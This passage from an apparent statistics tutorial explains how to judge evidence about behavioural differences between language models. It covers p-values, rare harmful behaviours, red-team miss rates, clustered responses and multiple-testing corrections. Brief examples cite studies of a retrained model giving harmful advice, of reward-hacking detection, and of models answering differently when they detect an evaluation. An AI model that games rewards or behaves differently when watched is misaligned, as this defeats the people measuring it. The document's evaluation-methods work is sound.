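where e is about 2.718, ln is the natural logarithm and p is below about 0.37. For p = 0.05, the maximum is about 2.5 to 1. These odds measure only the evidence from the data. To find the probability that a hypothesis is false, the researcher has to combine them with the proposer's record, as the last two columns do.

| p-value | Maximum odds in favour of a difference | Minimum chance of no difference, if half of hypotheses are true | The same, if one in five is true |
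|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 to 1 | 29% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 8 to 1 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.005 | 14 to 1 | 7% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 53 to 1 | 2% | 7% |

If one in five of a proposer's hypotheses is true, a hypothesis with a p-value of exactly 0.05 is still more likely to be false than true.

Sellke and colleagues also illustrate this with simulated drug trials in which half the drugs do nothing. Among drugs with a p-value close to 0.05, at least 23% do nothing, and typically closer to 50%. The 23% assumes that every effective drug has the effect size most likely to produce such a p-value, which raises the odds that a drug works to about 3.7 to 1.

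The bound is for two-sided tests, but the researcher can use the one-sided p-value in the formula if they fixed the direction beforehand and the gap went that way. In the running example, the one-sided p-value of 0.029 gives at most 3.6 to 1, and the two-sided p-value of 0.059 gives at most 2.2 to 1. Neither is strong support for a machine-written hypothesis.

Some statisticians object to this argument. *The “P-values overstate the evidence against the null” fallacy* (2017) cites Casella and Berger, who replied to an earlier version of the argument that gave "no difference" a starting probability of 50%. They argued that putting so much probability on a single value biases the analysis towards the null hypothesis, and that the conclusion depends heavily on which alternatives the analyst considers.

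The objection seems reasonable for AI models, since two different models will hardly ever have exactly the same rate. But Sellke and colleagues point out that a null hypothesis of exactly zero is a good approximation to one that allows any difference below a quarter of a standard error. With 100 responses per group and rates near 50%, that covers differences up to about 1.8 percentage points, and many of a proposer's hypotheses plausibly describe differences that small. With 10,000 responses per group, it would cover less than 0.2 points, and the objection would be much stronger. Sellke and colleagues also note a bias in the other direction, since their formula gives the most favourable odds for a difference and the real odds are usually lower.

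*Redefine Statistical Significance Part XV* describes a related dispute. A group of 72 researchers proposed 0.005 as a better threshold for strong claims, because p-values near 0.05 are weak evidence. A group of 88 replied that researchers should choose a threshold to suit the context. In a study with 100 responses per group, moving from 0.05 to 0.005 would raise the gap needed for significance from 14 points to 20 and reduce the power to detect a true 10-point gap from 29% to 8%. The stricter threshold would therefore need a larger sample, about 660 responses per group for 80% power to detect that 10-point gap.

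A p-value near 0.05 is also fragile. If the judge had found a clarifying question in 36 of group A's responses and 22 of group B's, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.029. Relabelling two of the 36 gives the running example, with a p-value of 0.059. A judge that agrees with a person 93% of the time would differ from that person on about 14 of the 200 labels. Even if the true gap were exactly the 14 percentage points between 36 and 22, a second study of the same size would reach significance only about 59% of the time.

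### Rare behaviours

When a behaviour is rare, the number of prompts on which it appears matters more than the total number of prompts. The frequency and accuracy figures that Kempf and colleagues calculated on 500 held-out prompts show why. Multiplying them out gives how many prompts led the judge to pick the predicted model and how many led it to pick the other one. A sign test then compares the two counts, as McNemar's exact test does.

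One hypothesis was that the retrained Qwen model gives harmful advice. The judge found a difference on 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%) and picked the retrained model every time (an accuracy of 100%). The chance of 17 fair coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)¹⁷, or about 0.00002.

A hundred prompts would typically have produced three or four such cases. Even if all of them went the same way, the two-sided p-value would be 0.25 for three cases and 0.125 for four. It can't fall below 0.05 with fewer than six cases. At a frequency of 3.4%, a sample of 100 prompts has only about a 13% chance of containing six or more. About 230 prompts would raise that chance to 80%.

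The table makes the same comparison for several of Kempf and colleagues' hypotheses. The columns for 100 prompts show a typical result at the same frequency and accuracy.

| Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy | Right and wrong, 500 prompts | p-value | Right and wrong, 100 prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained Qwen gives shorter responses | 82.6% | 94.2% | 389 and 24 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 78 and 5 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
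| Gemini preview uses clearer formatting and headings | 87.4% | 70.0% | 306 and 131 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 61 and 26 | 0.0002 |
| Gemini preview uses more tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 55 and 2 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 11 and 0 | 0.001 |
| Retrained Qwen gives harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 17 and 0 | 0.00002 | 3 and 0 | 0.25 |
| Retrained Qwen promotes aggressive growth strategies | 3.4% | 82.4% | 14 and 3 | 0.01 | 3 and 1 | 0.6 |

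A hundred prompts would have been enough for the three hypotheses about length and formatting, but not for the two about risky or harmful advice. This makes such a test less useful for finding safety problems, which may well be rarer than style changes.

An accuracy of 100% also looks more precise than it is. With 17 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 100% for accuracy and from 2.1% to 5.4% for the frequency. Kempf and colleagues calculate their intervals across hypotheses. Those intervals describe how a method's hypotheses perform on average, so they don't measure the uncertainty of the result for harmful advice.

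Choosing prompts that are more likely to elicit the behaviour is often more efficient than adding more prompts of the same kind. If questions about money and health drew harmful advice ten times as often as ordinary prompts do, 100 of them would produce about 34 cases. The researcher would then have to limit the claim to questions about money and health before testing it.

When a behaviour is rare in both groups, detecting a difference takes many more responses. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 4,670 responses per group. With only 100 per group, the behaviour would most likely appear once or not at all in each.

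Red-team evaluations try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how likely they are to miss it. If a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, the chance that 100 prompts reveal nothing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so finding no misbehaviour in 100 prompts is weak evidence of safety. That chance drops below 5% only with 299 or more prompts.

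Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift belief from a harm rate of 1% to one of 0.5%. Each clean response multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by 0.995 / 0.99. If the prompts are independent, these factors multiply, so 100 clean responses shift the odds by a factor of only 1.7. A factor of 2 takes 138 clean responses, and a factor of 10 takes 458.

A single harmful response, if others can reproduce it, shows that the model can produce it, though no number of clean responses proves that it can't. So if a proposer's example is alarming enough, the researcher can report the example as proven even though the claim about rates is still untested.

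### When a hundred items are enough

Suppose that 70 of group A's 100 responses contain a clarifying question and 40 of group B's do. The z-test gives a p-value of about 0.00002, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap is 17 to 43 points. By Sellke and colleagues' formula, the odds in favour of a difference could be as high as 1,700 to 1. Even if the judge had wrongly counted five of group A's responses and missed five of group B's, the corrected counts would be 65 and 45, and the p-value would still be below 0.005.

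Even fewer observations can be enough if the models differ sharply on each one. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies a language model from its one-word answers to questions that ask it to name, say, a bird or a dessert. With two answers to each of 20 questions, it picked the right model from its panel 95.8% of the time. The researchers chose the 20 questions for how well they separated the models on half of each model's answers, then measured accuracy on the other half. With 20 randomly chosen questions, accuracy was still 87.9%.

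This is possible because the test combines 20 questions. Two answers to a question about birds would be poor evidence of how often a model names the robin. *Forty Questions* tests whether the answers as a whole fit one model better than the others, which is easier than validating a description of a single difference.

Kaur gives a general way to compare procedures, by how far their results shift the odds between two kinds of model. Suppose a test provokes a behaviour in 90% of attempts on one kind of model and 10% on another. One failed attempt shifts the odds towards the second kind by 9 to 1. If the two kinds instead respond harmfully to 0.1% and 0.05% of ordinary benchmark prompts, it would take roughly 4,400 prompts, all with clean responses, to shift the odds as far. A test that succeeds 90% of the time on both kinds provides no evidence about which kind a model is, however many times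 the researcher runs it.

Statisticians disagree about whether a given p-value is weaker evidence when the sample is small. Ronald Fisher, who helped popularise significance tests, thought that the p-value fully accounts for sample size. Richard Peto and nine other statisticians wrote in 1976 that the same p-value is usually stronger evidence in a large trial. Others have argued that it is stronger evidence in a small study, because the difference must be larger to reach the same p-value.

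Much of the disagreement depends on what the reader knows. A reader who learns only that a result was significant at 0.05 should trust it more if it came from a large sample. The evidence is about 6 to 1 by Bayarri and colleagues' ratio when power is 29%, and nearly 20 to 1 when power is close to 100%.

The comparison changes if the reader knows that the p-value was exactly 0.05. With 100 responses per group, that p-value corresponds to an observed gap of about 14 points. It is about three times as likely to occur if the true gap is 10 points as if it is zero. With 10,000 responses per group, the same p-value corresponds to an observed gap of 1.4 points. A true 10-point gap would almost never produce so small an observed gap, so the result is strong evidence against a 10-point gap even though it is statistically significant. A small sample is therefore no reason to dismiss 70 against 40 if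 the test's other assumptions hold.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

A test with 29% power will miss a true 10-point gap 71% of the time, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the groups don't differ. Even if both groups had asked a clarifying question in 28 of 100 responses, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −12 to +12 points.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* reports a correlation of −0.16 across six models (p = 0.77, interval from −0.85 to 0.70) and rightly calls it inconclusive, because an interval that wide is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

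To show that two groups are alike, the researcher needs an *equivalence test*. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter. The researcher then tests whether the gap is below the upper end of the margin and whether it is above the lower end, each at the 0.05 level. Both tests must succeed, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely inside the margin.

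With 100 responses per group and rates of 28%, the 90% interval extends about 10.4 points on either side of the observed gap. Even identical counts near those rates could not show that the groups are within 10 points of each other. If the groups are the same, a test needs about 345 responses per group for 80% power to show that they are within 10 points, and about 1,380 to show that they are within 5. A company that claims a new model behaves like the old one therefore needs at least as much data as a company looking for a difference.

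Kempf and colleagues' experiment illustrates a further limit. It used a version of Google's Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The model did so when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but neither of the two diffing methods tested found this behaviour. Another model rated only 57 of the 1,000 discovery prompts as likely to reveal it. On those 57, both the trained model and the original assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Kempf and colleagues then tested the 513 most suitable prompts from a pool of 19,855 and again found no significant difference.

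The second test is some evidence that the two models behave similarly on prompts of this kind, although an equivalence test with a stated margin would show how similar. But the wedding question had already revealed a difference between them, and prompts that don't reveal it can't show that it doesn't exist, however many are tested.

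## Repeated prompts and several models per group

The calculations so far treated every response in a group as separate evidence, which is reasonable when each answers a different prompt. Many studies instead collect several answers to each prompt, or put several models in each group. Responses from the same prompt or model then form clusters of similar responses, and a test that ignores this can make weak evidence look strong.

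### How much a repeated answer is worth

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model's five runs either all passed or all failed on 80% of the problems.

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variance in the labels that comes from differences between prompts:

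ρ = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + variance within prompts)

ρ is 1 if a model always asks a clarifying question on some prompts and never does on the others, and 0 if it is equally likely to ask one on every prompt.

The average of m independent labels, each with variance v, has a variance of v/m. When the labels are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of answers adds a further ρv to the variance of their sum, so the variance of the average becomes

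(mv + m(m − 1)ρv) / m² = (v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The last factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the equivalent number of independent responses, as the formula for panels of judges did for votes. With 20 prompts, 5 answers to each and a ρ of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so the 100 responses carry about as much information as 38 independent ones.

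Suppose the running example's 34 and 22 clarifying questions came from such a design, with 20 prompts for group A and 20 different ones for group B. The standard error of the gap would grow by a factor of √2.6, from about 6 points to about 10, and the two-sided p-value would rise from 0.059 to 0.24.

Collecting more answers to the same prompts soon stops helping, because even an unlimited number of answers to one prompt is worth at most 1/ρ independent answers. With a ρ of 0.4, the limit is 2.5 independent answers per prompt, or 50 for all 20 prompts. The same limit applies when a judge rates one response repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of an item from one benchmark were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and the instructions.

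Measured values of ρ vary widely. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four models 120 questions, such as who is the best estate agent in a given city. The study asked each model every question five times and recorded whether each response named a person. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considered another kind of cluster, in which the prompts differ but share content. In MGSM, for example, each school mathematics question appears in several languages.

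| Data | Responses | Responses per cluster | ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 100 | 5 | 0.40 | 2.6 | 38 |
| Zhou and colleagues, median model | 495 | 5 | 0.74 | 4.0 | 124 |
| Żatuchin, all four models | 2,400 | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 | 407 |
| Miller, MGSM | 2,500 | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 | about 700 |

The value for MGSM follows from Miller's finding that accounting for clusters made the standard error 1.88 times as large. The factor was 3.05 for DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 for another reading test. Researchers should therefore estimate ρ from their own data. Zhou and colleagues note that their high values partly reflect a low randomness setting and problems that were mostly very easy or very hard for a given model.

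The correction is needed when the claim covers prompts beyond those in the test, as a proposer's hypothesis usually does. If a company cares only about 20 fixed prompts, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, and every extra answer makes the estimate more precise. In Zhou and colleagues' data, an interval that treated all 495 runs as independent was about half the correct width for a claim about new problems and about twice the correct width for a claim about the same 99 problems.

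A study also has to report whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't report how many of those were bad, so readers can't work out the share of bad responses.

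### When both groups answer the same prompts

Giving both groups the same prompts changes the calculation, because what matters is then how much the gap itself varies from prompt to prompt. With n prompts and K answers per group to each, Miller's formula for the standard error of the gap is

√((ω² + a/K + b/K) / n)

Here ω² is the variance of the true gap across prompts, and a and b are the average variances of each group's answers to a single prompt. Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks the last two terms but not the first.

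The table applies this to the running example, assuming that ρ is 0.4 in each group and that prompts affect the two groups about as similarly as in the earlier paired example. These assumptions give ω² = 0.028, a = 0.135 and b = 0.103.

| Design | Responses per group | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts for A and 20 others for B, 5 answers each | 100 | 10.1 |
| 100 prompts for A and 100 others for B, 1 answer each | 100 | 6.3 |
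| The same 20 prompts, 1 answer each | 20 | 11.5 |
| The same 20 prompts, 5 answers each | 100 | 6.1 |
| The same 20 prompts, unlimited answers | unlimited | 3.7 |
| The same 100 prompts, 1 answer each | 100 | 5.2 |

When models share prompts, repeated answers add more precision than the simple design effect implies. Five answers to each of the same 20 prompts give nearly the same standard error as 100 unrelated responses, because pairing reduces the error by about as much as repetition increases it. This match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen and would not hold with a larger ω². For a fixed number of responses, new prompts are still better than repeated ones. Repetition makes sense mainly when good prompts are scarce or expensive.

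### Four ways to analyse repeated answers

Suppose both groups gave five answers to the same 20 prompts, with 34 clarifying questions from group A and 22 from group B. Subtracting group B's count from group A's on each prompt gives the following:

| Group A's questions minus group B's | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The researcher can pick one answer from each group at random for every prompt and ignore the rest. McNemar's test then applies, but only 20 pairs remain, so this wastes data that have already been collected. If the data are still to be collected, one answer per prompt is a good plan, since the same number of answers would cover 100 prompts.

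**Averaging within each prompt.** The researcher reduces the answers to each prompt to one number, the difference between the two groups' shares. Here the 20 differences range from −40 to +60 points, with an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 27.8. The standard error is 27.8/√20, or 6.2 points, and a t-test on the 20 differences gives p = 0.07. Miller recommends this averaging and warns against pooling all the answers.

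**Clustered standard errors.** This method keeps the individual answers but adds up their deviations within each prompt before squaring them:

standard error = √(sum over prompts of (sum of the deviations within the prompt)²) / number of answer pairs

The standard error grows when answers to the same prompt err in the same direction, because their deviations add up, while unrelated deviations tend to cancel. Here the standard error is 6.1 points, almost the same as from averaging. The method is more useful when prompts have different numbers of answers, or when several prompts are versions of one request and belong in the same cluster.

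**Resampling whole prompts.** A *cluster bootstrap* imitates the drawing of a new set of prompts:

1. Draw 20 prompts at random from the 20, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, take all the answers from both groups.
3. Calculate the gap between the groups.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the confidence interval, here roughly 0 to 24 points.

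*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models mishandle long-term memories, uses this method for its failure rates. It draws each prompt together with every response to it, because responses to one prompt are likely to fail in the same way. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests models against simulated fraud, draws whole families of related scenarios and uses the same draws for every model. A comparison of two groups also needs to use the same draws for both, or it loses the benefit of shared prompts.

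Resampling by cluster doesn't always change much. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals in 1,200 pairs drawn from 200 sets of background papers. Resampling the sets instead of the pairs widened the intervals for four models by 11% to 27% and left their ranking unchanged. In one comparison in *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), 800 transcripts came from 761 different prompts, so there was little clustering to correct.

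### Too few prompts

All these methods rely on a reasonably large number of prompts. In the example above, dividing the gap by the clustered standard error and using the normal curve gives p = 0.048, while the t-test on the prompt averages, which uses a wider curve, gives 0.07. A sign-flip test on whole prompts, which needs neither curve, gives 0.10. A researcher with 20 prompts should use the t-test or the sign-flip test, since both are more cautious.

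Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with clustered questions and found that even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave intervals with the right coverage across sample sizes.

The problem is worse for rare behaviours. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 84 responses to each of 20 items. For one effect on harmful responses, the standard test gave p = 0.025 and a cluster bootstrap gave p = 0.18. The researchers kept the standard test's result because the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, and they attributed the bootstrap's higher p-value to resamples with almost no variation in harmful compliance. Their explanation is plausible, but a result that depends this much on the method should be tested on more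 items before anyone relies on it.

Żatuchin's comparison of languages had many responses but only nine questions, each with an exact translation. Models named a person in 36.7% of the 180 responses to the English versions and 15.6% of the 180 responses to the translations. An ordinary z-test, which treats every response as independent, would give a p-value of about 0.000005. Allowing for clustering raised it to 0.074, and Żatuchin concluded that nine pairs of questions were too few to establish whether the languages differed.

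### Claims about a kind of model

Responses from the same model also form a cluster. Suppose group A contains three models trained with one method, group B contains three trained with another, and each model gives 1,000 responses. The models in group A ask clarifying questions in 50%, 30% and 22% of their responses, and those in group B do so in 30%, 20% and 16%. The group averages are again 34% and 22%.

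Pooling the responses gives 3,000 per group and a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. This is strong evidence that these three models, taken together, ask more questions than those three, but not strong evidence about the training methods. The models within each group differ a great deal, so another three models trained by the first method might average 25%. A t-test on the six rates, which treats each model as one observation, gives p = 0.27.

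The design effect explains the discrepancy. Only about 6% of the variance in the labels comes from differences between models within a group, but with 1,000 responses per model, that is enough to produce a design effect of about 65. For a claim about training methods, each group's 3,000 responses therefore give about as much information as 46 independent responses.

With three models in each group, a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.1. If the training method makes no difference, all 20 ways of dividing the six models into two groups of three are equally likely. Two of these divisions give the most extreme results, one in each direction.

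| Models per group | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

More responses per model do not change these figures. A t-test can give a lower p-value because it relies on the assumption that the models' rates follow a bell curve. For rates of 33%, 34% and 35% in one group and 21%, 22% and 23% in the other, it gives a p-value of about 0.0001. The close agreement within each group is persuasive, but three models per group are too few to check whether the rates follow a bell curve.

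### Mixed-effects models

Pooling every response ignores the differences between models, while reducing each model to one rate discards information about the prompts. A *mixed-effects model* is the usual compromise. For yes-or-no labels it has the form

log-odds of a yes = baseline + group effect + prompt effect + model effect

The goal is to estimate the group effect. The software treats the prompt effects as random draws from one bell curve and the model effects as random draws from another, and it estimates the width of each curve from the data. If models within a group differ widely, the estimate of the group effect is more uncertain. Adding another term lets the gap between the groups vary from prompt to prompt.

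How far a result generalizes depends on which sources of variation the analysis includes. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes this point about language models that rate language learners' work, treating the wording of the instructions, the model and the repeated run as separate sources of variation. Close agreement between repeated runs of one model with one wording supports a conclusion only about that model and that wording. Likewise, an analysis of training methods that includes a prompt effect but omits the model effect supports a claim only about the models tested, although its output looks the same as that of an analysis with both effects.

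A mixed-effects model also can't make up for a shortage of models. With three per group, it has only six models for estimating how much models vary, and the estimate may be near zero by chance. The result is then nearly the same as if the responses had been pooled, and the p-value is tiny again.

### Models with a common origin

Even five models per group may amount to fewer than five independent observations, because developers often build several models from one base model, train them on overlapping data, or use one model's outputs to train another. For example, three variants of the same base model may all ask clarifying questions because the base model did.

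Two studies of models as judges suggest how strong such resemblance can be. The judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families, but their errors were still highly correlated. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on software packages. The variance in the number of yes votes was about 3.1 times what independent votes would have produced, so the five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones. This figure overstates the problem, because models that correctly recognise the same packages also vote alike. Both studies measure agreement on individual items, not similarity in overall rates, so neither gives a correction that could be applied to a comparison of training methods.

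If every model in group A comes from one base model and every model in group B from another, no analysis can separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the base. A researcher who can train the models can avoid this by applying both methods to each of several bases and comparing the results within each base. If six bases all favour the same method, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for five.

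### An audit of one model against seven

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether the version of DeepSeek-R1 on its developer's service answers politically sensitive questions about China differently from other models. They put 100 questions to it and to seven baseline models. They then used software to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far each model's response was from the others'. DeepSeek-R1's average distance was 0.0561, compared with 0.0227 for the baselines, and a one-sided t-test gave p = 2.4 × 10⁻²⁸.

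This test treats each question as one unit. The p-value corresponds to about 110 degrees of freedom, which is close to the number of questions, whereas a test that treated each of the eight models as one unit could have no more than six. Questions are the right unit for the claim that this deployment of DeepSeek-R1 differs from the average of the other seven models on questions like these. The test does not measure how unusual DeepSeek-R1 is among models in general.

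Arbabi and Kerschbaum repeated the test with each of the eight models in turn as the target. On 100 questions about sensitive topics in the United States, Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from the rest with p = 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. Yet its average distance was less than two standard deviations above the mean of the other seven models, and Meta's chatbot had a slightly higher average distance. Arbabi and Kerschbaum attribute such results to differences in style, and neither model stood out when language models judged the responses for evasiveness and refusals. But some results like this are to be expected whenever the test treats the question as the unit of analysis, because no two models are identical and 100 questions can be enough to detect a small, consistent difference.

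The DeepSeek-R1 result is much stronger. On the questions about China, the other seven models' average distances all lay between 0.0259 and 0.0287, and DeepSeek-R1's was more than 20 standard deviations above their mean. A permutation test would still give a p-value no lower than 1/8, because one model out of eight has to rank first, but here the size of the gap is more informative than the rank.

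The audit assumes that the models are independent, although its panel includes a second deployment of DeepSeek-R1, hosted by Amazon, and two deployments of Llama 4. This overlap is useful for the claim about a particular service, because the Amazon-hosted version did not stand out on the same questions. That suggests the difference came from how DeepSeek deployed its model and not from the underlying model alone. To support a claim that Chinese developers' services in general avoid these questions, the audit would have needed services from several Chinese developers, but it tested only one.

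## Testing many hypotheses at once

The sample sizes and p-values so far are for a single hypothesis, but a proposer usually writes dozens. Suppose it writes 60 and all of them are false. At a cut-off of 0.05, the researcher should expect 60 × 0.05 = 3 of them to pass by luck and look like validated differences. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

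### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy is to divide the cut-off by the number of hypotheses. With 60 hypotheses, each one passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%, because it can't exceed the sum of the chances for the individual tests. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

The correction makes real differences harder to detect when samples are small. With 100 responses per group and rates near 50%, the observed gap has to be about 24 percentage points to be statistically significant, instead of 14 without the correction. Detecting a true difference between 60% and 40% with 80% power requires about 210 responses per group instead of 95.

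A large validation set makes it much easier for real differences to pass the corrected cut-off. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a system that looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines drew more clicks or which party a speaker belonged to. A small neural network breaks each text down into features, and a language model describes the most predictive ones in words. The system wrote 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets, and the researchers tested them on held-out sets of 4,400 to 12,000 items, at a cut-off of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 passed, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. In a comparison of two model groups with 6,000 responses each, a gap of just under 3 percentage points would pass the same cut-off. With 100 responses each, the gap would have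 to be 21 points.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg rule

Bonferroni's correction guards against even one false positive. A researcher who plans to follow up on a list of findings may accept a few false ones if most are true. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule limits the false discovery rate instead, where a "discovery" is any hypothesis that the procedure accepts. For K hypotheses and a target rate α, it works as follows:

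1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with α × k / K.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and accept the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values.

Suppose a proposer writes 20 hypotheses. The six smallest p-values are in the table, and the other 14 are all above 0.12. The target is 10%.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
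| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.030 |

The first five are below their thresholds and the sixth is not. None of the other 14 can pass, because the highest threshold is only 0.10. The rule therefore accepts five hypotheses. Without correction, six would pass at 0.05, and under Bonferroni only the first would. With a target of 5%, Benjamini–Hochberg would accept three.

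The thresholds come from a rough estimate of the share of false discoveries. If the researcher accepts every hypothesis with a p-value up to 0.021, chance should produce at most 20 × 0.021 = 0.42 false positives on average, which is 8.4% of the five accepted. Raising the cut-off to 0.04 would allow for 0.8 false positives among six, or 13%.

Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, collects short proofs of the rule's guarantees. If the p-values of the false hypotheses are independent of one another and of the rest, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the false discovery rate is exactly α times the share of hypotheses that are false. With a 10% target, if 15 of the 20 are false, the rate is 7.5%. This is an average over repeated studies, so a particular list of five discoveries could contain no false ones or two. When every hypothesis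 is false, every discovery is false, so the rate equals the chance of reporting any discovery. With the same target, the useless proposer's 60 hypotheses would produce an empty list nine times out of ten.

Tests on the same responses are rarely independent. The guarantee also holds under a form of positive dependence, roughly meaning that a low p-value for a false hypothesis never makes low p-values for the others less likely. Tests of "uses headings" and "uses bullet points" probably meet this condition. One-sided tests of "is more formal" and "is more casual" do not, because responses that lower one p-value raise the other.

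For p-values with any other kind of dependence, Wang shows that the rate could be higher by a factor of up to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

which is about 3.6 for 20 hypotheses and 4.7 for 60. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction divides α by this factor. Applied to the 20 p-values above, it leaves one discovery instead of five. The factor covers the most adversarial case, so the uncorrected rule will usually do better than the bound suggests, but nobody can tell by how much from the p-values alone.

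### Which hypotheses to count

K has to include every hypothesis the researcher tested on the validation set. If the researcher drops the 14 failures and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to the remaining six, the sixth threshold becomes 0.10 and all six pass.

Hypotheses that the researcher discarded using only the discovery set do not count toward the number of tests, because the validation responses did not influence that choice. Picking hypotheses by hand before validation, as with D5's 21 discoveries, therefore leaves the guarantee intact, but only for the hypotheses picked. Cutting 60 hypotheses to the 10 most promising also raises the Bonferroni cut-off from 0.0008 to 0.005, which makes real differences among those 10 easier to detect.

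The 10% target may not hold if the researcher hand-picks results afterwards. Suppose the rule accepts five hypotheses and the researcher publishes only the two most surprising. The target applied to the full list of five, and surprising claims may well be the ones most likely to be false. The researcher should publish all five and then say which two seem most interesting.

Paraphrases can also make a hypothesis pass without any new evidence. Suppose that one of 19 hypotheses has a p-value of 0.008 and the rest have large ones. The first threshold is 0.1/19, or about 0.005, so nothing passes. If the proposer had written that hypothesis in two wordings and the judge had labelled every response identically for both, there would be 20 hypotheses, two of them with p = 0.008. The second threshold would be 2 × 0.1/20, or 0.010, so both would pass.

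Duplicates can also make other hypotheses pass the test. If the proposer had written the strongest of the 20 hypotheses in the table in five wordings, there would be 24 hypotheses and ten p-values at or below 0.04. The tenth threshold would be 0.042, so the hypothesis with p = 0.04 would now pass. The researcher could announce ten discoveries, but only six would be distinct. If one of the five hypotheses without duplicates is false, 10% of the announced discoveries are false, but 17% of the distinct ones are.

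The remedy is to merge equivalent hypotheses before looking at the validation set. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, had language models write claims about machine-learning settings that existing tables of results could prove or disprove. They merged identical claims and equivalent ones, such as "raising this setting has a higher effect" and "lowering it has a lower effect". In a comparison of model groups, a similar pair would be "group A asks clarifying questions more often" and "group B more often answers without asking one".

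Claims can also recur when a researcher runs a proposer many times, which reduces the independent evidence just as repeated prompts do. Yang and Shi tested a two-step method that drafts 30 claims and keeps 10. Per run, it produced 1.77 more true claims than direct generation, after subtracting the number that a panel of other models predicted. Resampling only the runs gave a 90% interval of 1.30 to 2.25. But the method chose many of the same claims across runs, and resampling the claims as well widened the interval to 0.38 to 3.30.

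Madras and colleagues try to prevent duplicates by instructing the proposer to make each new hypothesis different from the earlier ones. For example, they warn it not to follow a success with "classic tacos" by merely proposing "classic burritos". Movva and colleagues deal with duplicates in the analysis. They put all 20 hypotheses into one regression and count a property only if it helps predict the outcome after accounting for the other 19. This discourages padding the list with near-duplicates, but two overlapping properties can each make the other look unnecessary, so a hypothesis about a real difference may fail.

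### E-values and the e-BH rule

E-values offer a way around the dependence condition. A *calibrator* converts a p-value into an e-value:

E = κ × p^(κ−1)

The researcher chooses κ, a number between 0 and 1, before seeing the data. With κ = 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value of 2.2, 0.01 gives 5, 0.0001 gives 50, and 1 gives 0.5. If there is no difference and all p-values are equally likely, these e-values average exactly 1, as the definition requires. Sellke and colleagues used the same family of curves but chose the most favourable one after seeing the p-value.

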